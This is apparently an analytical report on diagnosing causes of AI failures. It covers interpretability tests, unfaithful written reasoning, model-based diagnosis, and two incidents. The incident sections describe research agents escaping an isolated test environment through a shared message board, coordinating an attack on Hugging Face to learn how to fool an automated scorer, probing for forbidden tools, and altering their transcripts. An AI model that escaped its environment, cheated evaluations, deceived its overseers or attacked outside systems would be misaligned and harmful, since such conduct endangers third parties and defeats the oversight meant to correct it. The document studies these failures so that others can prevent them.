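Changing the same features in opposite directions produced opposite errors, which is better evidence than a graph alone. But the researchers don't report how much of the error these features explain. They also had to make changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity, which they take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. In one test, activating the "unknown name" features failed to make Claude decline to name Michael Jordan's sport.

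A fairer but-for test would lower the "known answer" features in the Karpathy prompt only to zero, their level in the Batson prompt. In the Dallas example, inhibiting a feature meant setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which goes beyond switching it off. If the model declines only when the features are set below zero, they can control whether it answers, but their ordinary activity may not have been decisive.

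The explanation also covers only the part of the failure in which Claude answered instead of declining. The researchers offer a plausible guess that Claude named that particular paper because both Karpathy and the paper are well known in deep learning. By design, the method copies attention patterns from the original run without explaining them, and it collects whatever the features fail to reproduce into error terms that nobody can interpret.

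Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their examples from those successes, but someone investigating a particular failure can't choose an easier case. When the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, but each graph traces a single piece of output. An agent may write thousands of words in one run, so the investigator would first have to find the decisive step by other means.

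### Why changing the output is not enough

Showing that a component can change the output does not establish that it caused this failure. An investigator can also wrongly rule out a component that did cause it, because models often have backup pathways. Suppose component A produces a wrong answer, and component B would have produced the same answer if A had been inactive. Replacing A's activity activates B, so the answer stays wrong and A looks irrelevant. This is the overdetermination problem of the two rocks and the bottle. As in Halpern's modified definition, the investigator could hold B at its original, inactive value while replacing A. But that requires knowing about B, and freezing every later component instead would also block A's normal effects through them.

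Patching can also put the model into a state that it would never reach by itself. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier work on dormant directions, which are patterns of activity that ordinary inputs don't produce but that change the output when an intervention activates them. A patch may then cause the failure by a route that the original run never used. Checking whether the patched activity falls within its usual range would catch some of these cases, but would miss those in which the new state is normal for other inputs and not for this one.

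The result also depends on the comparison run. Comparing the Karpathy prompt with the Batson prompt draws attention to features for familiar names. Comparing it with a question about an equally famous researcher, for whom Claude names a real paper, would keep familiarity similar and draw attention to how the model retrieves titles. Researchers can also replace a component's activity with zero or an average over many inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that this choice can change which circuit researchers find for the same model and task. This is the same decision as choosing a baseline for Shapley values, and investigators should report it for the same reason.

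### How many explanations pass the same tests?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could list all or nearly all of the possible explanations. An explanation has to specify which logical steps the network uses and where in the network they happen. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

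The researchers listed every possible circuit, ran each as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they went through the neurons layer by layer and listed every logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with each neuron's activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

The other approach starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then answers 1 if at least one is but not both. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answers 1 if either is true. The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

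To test whether a network uses a given algorithm, researchers replace an intermediate value computed from one input with the value computed from another. For example, on (0, 0), "at least one" is false, so the first algorithm answers 0. Replacing that value with the one from (1, 0), which is true, changes the answer to 1. The researchers then make the corresponding swap among the network's neurons and check whether the network also answers 1. Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

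Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms for the XOR network and found 159 ways to map them onto its neurons with 100% interchange accuracy. Both algorithms had such mappings, so even a perfect score did not show which one the network used.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, although the researchers left out the densest circuits to keep the search manageable. The median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

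These counts probably exaggerate the practical problem, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two incompatible explanations even if both would lead an engineer to the same repair. Spare capacity also raises the counts, since networks that learned up to four logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate. But the problem remained in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers have any.

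Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation needs only to predict and control behaviour, and that having several explanations is therefore harmless. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to stop false citations and has found a change that works, but less satisfactory for someone writing an incident report, who has to state why the system failed. Two explanations can make the same predictions for every test so far and different ones for the next case, as can parameter values that fit a failure rate equally well.

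### When an untrained network passes

In large models, researchers rarely expect an intermediate value to be stored in a few identifiable neurons. So they train an alignment map, which translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables and back, to maximize interchange accuracy. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if this map can be as complicated as necessary.

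They proved that, for any network and any algorithm for the same task, some map then matches the two perfectly. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task, that its internal activity preserves all the information about the input, and that each layer can reach a state that leads to any desired output. If the activity still identifies the input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's intermediate value itself and then write back whatever activity produces the required answer. A perfect score can therefore result from the map's computation even if the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

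In the experiments, such maps also matched networks that had learned nothing. One task was to judge whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. With the most complex map, a network with random weights reached an interchange accuracy of over 80% on this task, which has only two possible answers. On the task of completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, randomly initialised language models reached 100%. A score that high is poor evidence that a trained model uses the algorithm, because a model that cannot do the task can get it too.

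Complex maps also made it harder to say where a computation happens. With simple maps, interchange accuracy on the pairs task fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the information became less accessible there. With complex maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

### Do stricter tests help?

One response is to allow only linear maps, which can combine and rescale neurons' activity but can't carry out an elaborate computation of their own. In Sutter and colleagues' tests on a language model with 410 million parameters, linear maps scored close to perfect only once training was complete, roughly in step with the model's own performance. Testing on new material also helps. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the complex maps failed on the new names.

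Restricting the maps to linear ones could miss information that models store in non-linear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small networks trained to repeat sequences store some information this way, but reports no known case of a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. On that evidence, linear maps are a sensible default. Using them answers the objection that any network can match any algorithm, but does not guarantee that a match is real.

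Sutter and colleagues later explained why. One direction in a model's activity may distinguish between inputs while another changes the output. A linear map can connect the two during a test even if the model never does, creating what they call a parasite feature. In a deliberately absurd example, they linked the gender of a sentence's subject to whether the next verb is singular or plural. The intervention worked as if the model used gender to choose the verb form, although the model had no such rule.

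A more worrying case concerns how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, which it does with over 99% accuracy. A plausible hypothesis from an earlier benchmark is that the model computes whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the "carry" value for 27 + 64 with the value for 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers found a linear map that worked well for producing such changes. But they could also make the same carry signal shift answers by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition requires.

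The researchers then removed the two dimensions of activity that the map used. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. The dimensions could control the answer, but accuracy hardly depended on them. The researchers acknowledge that backup pathways could hide a larger role, so this is strong evidence but not proof that the model normally makes little use of them. Failure analysis should therefore pair each intervention that produces an error with one that removes the suspected cause from the model's ordinary computation.

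*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement between a model and an algorithm under interventions does not establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented.

### When different circuits do the same job

Some of the variety in explanations may come from the search methods. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave five language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a simple copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model has to write D. They used four sets of symbols, from common to rare in the training data, and a mixed control set. They searched for a circuit three times for each model and symbol set, which gave 75 circuits.

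The researchers conclude that the circuits are different samples of one mechanism, even though they differed in structure and the larger circuits for rare symbols might suggest that the models handle those symbols in a special way. Connections found with one set of symbols also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between common and rare symbols also worked. The researchers also conclude that the search often picks arbitrarily among interchangeable connections.

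A failure to find differences is convincing only if the method could have found them. The researchers therefore trained six small models that used different components for two rules, and their method detected the difference. On the copying task, the smallest advantage it could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They did not test for specialisation at particular positions in the text or among features within a component.

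This addresses part of the criticism from Méloux and colleagues, since 85 circuits need not mean 85 different mechanisms. An investigator can search several times and keep the connections that appear in most results. The other part of the criticism remains, because one stable circuit can still have several interpretations.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share an interpretation without choosing one. They create variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. The two models score 1 if a variant's internal activity is no closer to its own model's than to the other model's, and 0 if it is always closer to its own model's.

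To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that determine whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The four algorithms that sort the list scored 0.43 against one another on average, but only 0.01 against the two that count its entries. On the John-and-Mary task, models scored 0.73 on average within one family and 0.92 within another, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, although a few pairs of models from different families scored higher than Sun and Toneva could explain.

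An investigator could use such a test to see whether an update changed how a model does a task it has begun to fail. But the test needs a circuit to start from, and a low score would show only that something had changed, not what had changed or whether the change caused the failures.

### Written reasoning as a partial record

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is often the only evidence about internal conditions that an outside investigator can get. The text can influence the answer, because a model generates each word based on the words before it. But it may omit factors that influenced the answer, and it may describe steps that played no part.

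Lindsey and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model already represented a target answer internally before it finished its written calculation, and it worked backwards from that answer to make up an intermediate value that would lead to it. Someone reading only the text would wrongly think that the answer came from the calculation.

Explanations written after an answer are weaker evidence still, because they come too late to influence it. In a medical example, Claude recommended asking a tired, breathless patient about chest pain, then justified this with a list of heart conditions that chest pain could indicate. The attribution graph contained features for such conditions, but the researchers could not tell from it whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis.

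Anthropic's researchers say that their methods can sometimes reveal concerning reasoning that is not clear from the model's responses, but that the methods are very likely to miss important computation. Both statements concern a model from 2024. Individual examples also cannot show how often written reasoning leaves out what drove an answer.

That frequency determines how much an investigator can learn when the agent's written reasoning does not mention a fault. In the three-factor example, the hidden fault was active in 34% of failed runs. Suppose the reasoning mentions the fault in 90% of the runs where it is active, and never otherwise. If the reasoning in a failed run does not mention the fault, the probability that the fault was active falls from 34% to 5%. With a mention rate of 25% instead of 90%, the probability would fall only to 28%.

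An evaluator can estimate how often a model's reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by adding a condition known to influence answers, such as a misleading hint, and counting how often the reasoning mentions it in the runs where it changed the answer. The result applies most directly to similar conditions, because a model can quote a hint in its input, but a fault in its own computation may leave nothing for it to quote.

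## How were causes established in real AI incidents?

Investigators of a real incident usually have one chain of events to study, records kept for other purposes, and a few weeks to publish. The attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is an unusually well-documented example. OpenAI and a group of outside researchers each published a long report on it, and they disagree about what the agents were trying to achieve.

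OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents in an environment meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some of them turned a shared service into a message board, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

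### Three proposed causes

In its technical report, OpenAI blames a rare combination of three conditions: some tasks were impossible, the models kept working for a very long time instead of giving up, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned goal. The first two resemble the unsolvable task and the long budget in the three-factor example.

The evidence varies in strength. An association means that two things occur together more often than usual. A trend means that one thing rises with another or over time. In an experiment, someone changes a condition and observes the result.

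| Suspected cause | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had solved | Association |
| Persistence | Agents with more room to reason used the board more often | Trend |
| Messages from other agents | Most agents on the board joined the attack soon after one of them reported a success | Trend |
| Test set-up without production software and instructions | Adding both cut the behaviour to under 1% of its baseline | Experiment |

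The only experiment tested a fourth condition, which is not one of OpenAI's three.

### Impossible tasks

OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, while the other 700 made up 7%. Compared with the other tasks, agents discussed the unsolved ones at

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 47

times the rate per task.

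OpenAI does not say whether it counted each task once or counted every mention. If it counted each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700 tasks, even if they discussed all 198 unsolved ones. If it counted every mention, a few agents that mentioned tasks often could account for much of the 93%.

Two earlier cases fit the same pattern. On 8 May, an agent in a training run needed files from the internet it could not reach and tried at length to get around the restriction. Four days later, an agent missing a different file left the first request for help on a message board.

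The 47-fold difference is still not a causal effect. The usual methods for estimating causal effects assume that each agent's behaviour depends only on its own conditions, but these agents influenced one another, and some with identical tasks formed teams. If one agent with an impossible task starts a discussion and 20 others with the same task reply, counting agents gives 21 cases, although they are closer to one independent case. An unmeasured confounder would need to be very strong to produce a ratio of 47 (the E-value is about 93), but the E-value doesn't account for influence between agents.

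This influence also complicates the but-for test. An agent with an impossible task started the main message board. If that agent had received a solvable task, another agent would probably have started a similar board, because some agents had set up a smaller one about five hours earlier. So that one impossible task was probably not a but-for cause of the attack, even if the attack would not have happened without impossible tasks in general.

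"Never solved" is also only a proxy for "impossible". Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. That would be 269 to 359 tasks, well above the 198 without a correct answer. If both figures are right, models have produced correct answers to at least 71 impossible tasks, presumably by unintended routes. Some of the 198 may also be solvable but too hard for current models.

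The ratio depends on how many impossible tasks the proxy misses. Suppose 314 tasks (35%) are impossible, including all 198 unsolved ones. If agents never discussed the other 116, the ratio between impossible and possible tasks falls to about 25. If those 116 account for the remaining 7% of the discussion, agents never discussed a possible task, and the ratio is infinite.

Part of the difference may come from running time, since an agent that can't finish its task tends to keep running. If agents with unsolved tasks ran five times as long as the others, they would have discussed their tasks only about nine times as often per hour. Removing the impossible tasks would also remove this extra time, but limiting running time might prevent much of the harm without anyone having to identify those tasks.

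### Persistence

OpenAI gave its agents different limits on how much they could reason, and the chance that an agent used the board rose with its limit. This is better evidence than the pattern among tasks, because OpenAI set the limits. If OpenAI assigned the limits at random across tasks and models, the comparison amounts to an experiment, but the report does not describe how they were assigned.

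A longer run also gives an agent more chances to find the board. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding it each hour, it has a 10% chance over ten hours and a 38% chance over two days, even if it never becomes more willing to break rules. But OpenAI reports that agents turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on, which suggests that opportunity does not fully explain what happened.

OpenAI describes the effects of task difficulty and reasoning limits separately, so its figures don't show how the two combine. If long runs caused harm only on impossible tasks, as in the three-factor example, either a shorter limit or a benchmark without impossible tasks would have prevented most of the harm.

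The models also differed. About 95% of the agents in the attack used the research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol. To compare how likely each model was to attack, we would also need to know how many agents OpenAI launched with each, but Wijk and colleagues give only a combined figure of tens of thousands. Even with those numbers, comparing the two models could not distinguish the effects of training for persistence from those of training for collaboration.

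To find out where the behaviour came from, OpenAI reviewed written reasoning from a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents in that run increasingly probed their surroundings for tools they were not supposed to use. This sometimes let them complete a task and earn a reward, which would have reinforced the probing.

The mechanism is plausible, but OpenAI did no comparison run without those rewards. The model was presumably also becoming more capable over the same period, which alone may have led it to probe more.

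### Messages from other agents

On 11 July, one agent reported a first success against Hugging Face. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose quickly from about 20% to more than 90%. Some transcripts record agents dropping other projects after reading the news, so the messages very probably influenced them.

The size of that influence is harder to estimate, because Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the board. Tens of thousands of other agents ran without it, but they would make a poor comparison group. Many agents found the board while looking for ways to cheat, so they probably differed from the rest before they read any messages.

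Two unplanned events came closer to an intervention. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the shared service after earlier misuse, and the replacement erased an older message board. Agents had created new boards by the end of 8 July, so the behaviour could recur without the old messages. The old messages may still have had a lasting effect, because OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using such boards, and the model could have learned the behaviour then.

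The second event happened early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at once for unknown reasons. By then, all eleven agents that investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped, and the attack lost momentum. If only the coordinators had stopped, the loss of momentum would be good evidence that their messages drove the other agents. But many ordinary participants stopped at the same moment, and the attack had produced little that the agents could use. Either of these could also explain why it slowed.

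The three causes do not include human decisions, although OpenAI discusses some elsewhere in its report. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were already using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Whether that advice counts as a cause depends partly on what one considers normal practice, as in Halpern's account.

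It is also relevant to OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI can check when a monitor would have raised an alarm by running it on the old transcripts, but it cannot check in the same way whether the staff would then have stopped the agents.

### An experiment that changed several things

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. The baseline used a short, generic system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task). OpenAI then switched to a production system prompt and a production harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. In preliminary experiments, the rate of this behaviour could fall to less than 1% of the baseline.

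This is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's report about how to prevent such behaviour, because OpenAI changed the conditions itself, though it changed at least two at once. The table gives hypothetical rates under two explanations of the result.

| Set-up | If the prompt makes the difference | If the harness makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Neither changed | 20% | 20% |
| New prompt only | 0.1% | 20% |
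| New harness only | 20% | 0.1% |
| Both changed | 0.1% | 0.1% |

OpenAI reports only the comparison between the first and last rows, which are the same under both explanations. It is also possible that either change alone would be enough, or that both are needed.

One passage of the description refers to ChatGPT's production harness and another to the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Neither names the model or gives the number of runs. If the baseline were 20%, establishing a rate below 0.2% with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 runs without a failure. OpenAI had shut down the research model by 25 July, so the experiment may have used a different model from the one behind most of the attack.

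The experiment also does not test the three proposed causes. It suggests that a different set-up can prevent most of the behaviour on this benchmark, but it does not show what would have happened if OpenAI had kept the original set-up and removed the impossible tasks, shortened the runs or blocked the messages.

Cutting each agent's risk by 99% may also be too little when thousands of agents share their discoveries. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1% chance of breaking out of its environment, and better instructions cut this to 0.01%. The chance that at least one agent breaks out is still 63%, and if the agents share a message board, the others may learn from it how to break out too.

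### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and worked with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, covering roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen this way leaves out agents that behaved differently, as a collection of failure reports does. On the third visit, OpenAI provided a much larger set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main board.

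To check how complete the new set of transcripts was, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the action that produced each one. They succeeded for 93, and estimate that the transcripts cover slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board. The 95% interval for the share they could trace is about 86% to 97%. The agents had also altered parts of some transcripts.

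The investigators could not query the research model, so they could not rerun any of its transcripts with a different message or task. High coverage does not make up for this. They agreed with OpenAI that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, but they based this conclusion on records rather than on an intervention. Their scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the claims in OpenAI's own report were correct.

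The investigators also delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, because many transcripts were far too long to read. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any deliberate deception by the analysis agents, but say they can't rule it out.

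### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat "by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of them were more interested in how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of creating the main board, agents had found a way to generate each task's required answer without solving the task. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they looked for information that would help them fool it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes METR and Redwood as calling this the main reason for the attack.

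The investigators' figures come from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An analysis agent found signs that 97 of them wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and that 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, so at least 86 showed signs of both motives. When it had to pick a primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

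That difference is too uncertain to settle the matter. If the true split were 45 to 45 and the analysis agent misread a third of the second group, it would report 60 to 30. Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since a record of another agent's attempt could contain a solution, a clue about the scorer or both. They did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail. The classifications also depend on written reasoning, which can omit what influenced an action. The agents that joined in the busiest hour may also have had different motives from those that began the attack.

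The order of events favours Wijk and colleagues' account, because agents that could already generate the required answers had less reason to steal them. But OpenAI's timeline also contains evidence for OpenAI's account. In May, an agent searched Hugging Face for a file that its task required, and on 8 July, agents used the board to ask for public material about the evaluation tasks. Both accounts could be partly right if the agents first looked for solutions and later became more interested in the scorer.

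The two motives require different precautions. Keeping solutions off the internet would leave an agent nothing to copy, but would do little to stop one that is trying to understand the scorer.

The investigators' account also suggests a cause missing from OpenAI's list. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test never checked how agents obtained their answers, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had generated. Many might have done so and stopped if they had known this. The agents' mistaken belief about what the test checked may therefore be a but-for cause of the attack, although correcting it would have made cheating on the test easier.

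According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents formed the belief by reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym. They also report that the agents were told they would fail if they used anything but the specified flaw, so a warning against cheating may have contributed to the attack. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt, which makes this explanation hard for outsiders to test.

### A fault that engineers could undo

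Causes are easier to confirm when engineers can remove them one at a time. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude reported worse answers than usual. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) says these reports at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the worse answers to three separate bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

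FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* lists the repairs. On 2 September, engineers reversed a faulty setting that had corrupted some answers. On 4 September, they corrected how requests reached servers and removed a compiler error that affected the model Haiku 3.5. They removed the same error from another model, Opus 3, on 12 September. That day, Anthropic's public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that engineers had found the root causes and saw no ongoing problems.

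Each repair is an intervention that tests whether the fault caused the bad answers, and making the repairs on different dates strengthens the test. If the compiler error was the cause, bad answers should have become rarer in Haiku 3.5 from 4 September but continued in Opus 3 for another eight days. Engineers can also switch such a fault back on in a test copy and compare answers to the same requests with and without it. Reproducing the problem this way rules out coincidence as the reason it went away.

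Successful repairs don't rule out other causes. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that the reported problems "were due to infrastructure bugs alone". To support "alone", Anthropic would need to show that complaints returned to their usual level after the repairs and that nothing else improved at the same time.

OpenAI can't reproduce its incident so easily. A full rerun would require giving the research model thousands of tasks and enough freedom to attack someone again. A small, sealed rerun would be safer but might miss the behaviour. If one agent in 1,000 would start a message board, a test with 100 agents would produce a board less than 10% of the time.

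## Which further observation would best separate the remaining causes?

After reading the log, an investigator often has several explanations left and time for only a few more checks. For the three-factor agent, the investigator might look up the budget, ask an expert whether the task was solvable, or test for the hidden fault. In the 1980s, researchers studying circuit repair worked out how to choose between such checks. The investigator lists every explanation that fits, estimates how likely each is, and makes the check that should narrow the list most.

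### Listing the explanations that fit

Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) starts from a description of how each part of a system behaves when it works. If the description contradicts what the system did, at least one part must be abnormal. A diagnosis is a set of abnormal parts that removes the contradiction and includes no unnecessary parts. The theory doesn't need a list of the ways parts can fail.

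To find the diagnoses, Reiter uses conflict sets, which are groups of parts that cannot all be normal given the observation. A diagnosis must include at least one member of every conflict set. In the three-factor example, suppose that a solvable task, a short budget and an inactive fault count as normal. When the agent fails, there are two smallest conflict sets:

- the task (T) and the fault (H), because the agent always succeeds on a solvable task without a fault;
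- the budget (L) and the fault (H), because the agent always succeeds with a short budget and no fault.

An active fault resolves both conflicts by itself. If no fault is active, the task and the budget must both be abnormal. The diagnoses are therefore H alone, or T and L together.

This leaves out failures in which all three conditions held. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) keeps such larger sets and calculates each one's probability from how often each part fails. For the agent, these probabilities are the shares of failures found earlier: 65.5% for T and L without the fault, 31.0% for H alone, and 3.4% for both causes together.

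According to *DynamicHS* (2020), engineers have used model-based diagnosis on programs, circuits, robots and aircraft. The method is harder to apply to a language model than to the ordinary software around it, such as tools and filters, because nobody can write down what a working language model should output at each step.

### Choosing the most informative measurement

De Kleer and Williams measure the remaining uncertainty by its entropy,

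−Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each explanation. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The three explanations above have an entropy of 1.09 bits. For each possible measurement, the investigator calculates the entropy that each result would leave, averages these figures, and picks the measurement with the lowest average.

Suppose the investigator finds out whether the task was solvable. In 27.6% of failures it was, so the fault is the only possible explanation and no uncertainty remains. In the other 72.4%, the combination of T and L without the fault has a probability of 90.5% and each of the others has 4.8%, which gives an entropy of 0.55 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.40 bits, so learning T reduces the uncertainty by 0.69 bits.

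Learning H exactly yields 0.93 bits, and learning L yields 0.36. But investigators can seldom observe a hidden fault exactly. A probe that is right about H 80% of the time yields only 0.25 bits, less than looking up the budget in the log. The probe would have to be right about 85% of the time to yield as much information as the budget, and 96% of the time to yield as much as the task.

When nobody can estimate probabilities, the investigator can instead count the explanations that would remain after each observation. *A Model-Based Active Testing Approach to Sequential Diagnosis* (2014) gives an example with five possible diagnoses, where one measurement leaves either three or two of them, so the expected number remaining is 2.6.

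De Kleer and Williams show how a sensible sequence of measurements can point to the wrong part for a while. Their circuit has three multipliers and two adders, and one of its two outputs is 10 instead of 12. The faulty part is most likely one particular adder or one particular multiplier, so the procedure measures that multiplier's output. The output is correct, which raises the probability that the adder alone is faulty to 94%. But the adder works, and the faults are in another multiplier and the other adder, whose errors cancel out at the second output. Two more measurements raise the probability of the right pair to 97%. By then there is nowhere left to measure, and each of the other three parts still has a 1% chance of being faulty too.

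Such a double fault is rare, but an engineer who stopped at 90%, de Kleer and Williams's example threshold, would have replaced a working adder. They recommend a higher threshold when a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences.

The method also scores only one measurement at a time. Suppose an agent might have failed because two of its components were running different software versions. If both versions are equally common, checking one component gives no information about whether the versions match. The method would therefore give each check a score of zero, even though doing both would show whether there was a mismatch.

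Some of the method's assumptions fit AI agents poorly. De Kleer and Williams assume that parts fail independently, that all measurements take the same effort, and that faults don't come and go. If the agent's fault is active in a random 5% of runs, only a record from the failed run could help show whether the fault was active then, because a test the next day would be a separate run.

### Information that changes a decision

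An investigator can greatly reduce uncertainty without changing what anyone does next. Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021), in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, therefore rank factors by the expected value of partial perfect information. For a factor X, this is the expected cost of the best decision now minus the expected cost of the best decision after learning X. It is zero if no value of X would change the decision.

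Suppose a fault that was active in the failed run stays active until engineers rebuild the server. Rebuilding costs $1,000, and leaving an active fault in place costs $10,000, so rebuilding is worthwhile when the probability of an active fault is above 10%. If the engineers know only that the run failed, that probability is 34%, and they would rebuild. The table shows what each observation would add.

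| Observation | Information | Value |
|---|---|---|
| H exactly | 0.93 bits | $655 |
| T and L together | 0.89 bits | $345 |
| T | 0.69 bits | $34 |
| L | 0.36 bits | $0 |
| Probe for H, 80% right | 0.25 bits | $0 |

The probe is worthless here because even a negative result leaves a 12% chance of an active fault, so the engineers would rebuild anyway. Looking up the budget alone is worthless for the same reason. Looking up both the budget and the task is worth ten times as much as looking up the task alone, because if the records show that T and L both held, the probability of a fault falls to 5% and the engineers can skip the rebuild.

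These values depend on the costs. If rebuilding cost $400, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 4%, and the two log entries would have no value even together.

Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* that imperfect information about a factor cannot be worth more than learning the factor exactly. In the example, therefore, no probe for the fault could be worth more than $655. They also describe the choice between three possible sites for storing nuclear waste in Switzerland, where one criterion is the probability that erosion will expose the waste within a million years. A factor could change that probability substantially without changing which site is best, while a factor with a smaller effect could change the choice.

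Using the first-order index to decide what to learn first, as advised earlier, is a special case of using the value of information. Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou show that the two give the same ranking when the loss from a wrong estimate grows with the square of the error. The losses in deciding whether to rebuild a server follow a different pattern, so the rankings can differ. Value of information is also an incomplete guide, because an investigator writing an incident report may need to establish the cause even when every candidate leads to the same repair.

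### When no log can separate two faults

Suppose an agent that summarises contracts always leaves out the last page. Either the file reader cuts the page off or the model ignores it. If the log contains only the file and the summary, it will look the same for both faults, however many contracts the agent summarises.

*Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) calls a system diagnosable if observations reveal a fault within a bounded number of events, and isolatable if they also reveal the type of fault. The contract agent is diagnosable but not isolatable, because a reader can see that the last page is missing from the summary but not which type of fault occurred. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) extends diagnosability to sensors that sometimes misreport. It requires that, within a limited delay after a fault, every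 history that could have produced the same observations contains a fault.

Proving that an agent meets such a definition would require a complete description of what it can do, which nobody has for a language model. An engineer can much more easily prove that it doesn't, by finding two faults that would produce identical logs however long the agent ran. Engineers can look for such pairs before anything goes wrong.

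A new sensor or an intervention can separate the remaining causes. Saving the exact text the model receives would show whether the last page reached it. Alternatively, an engineer could paste the whole contract into the model's input. If the summary then covers the last page, the file reader is probably at fault.

Sensors take resources to run too, and *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (2010) reviews ways to find the smallest set that still allows diagnosis. Some sensors need to be on only after a particular event. In the three-factor example, an investigator needs to look up the budget only if the task was unsolvable, because a failure on a solvable task proves that the fault was active. An operator could similarly start detailed logging after an agent's first error message, but would have little record of an early mistake that caused no error message until much later.

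### Logs and planned experiments

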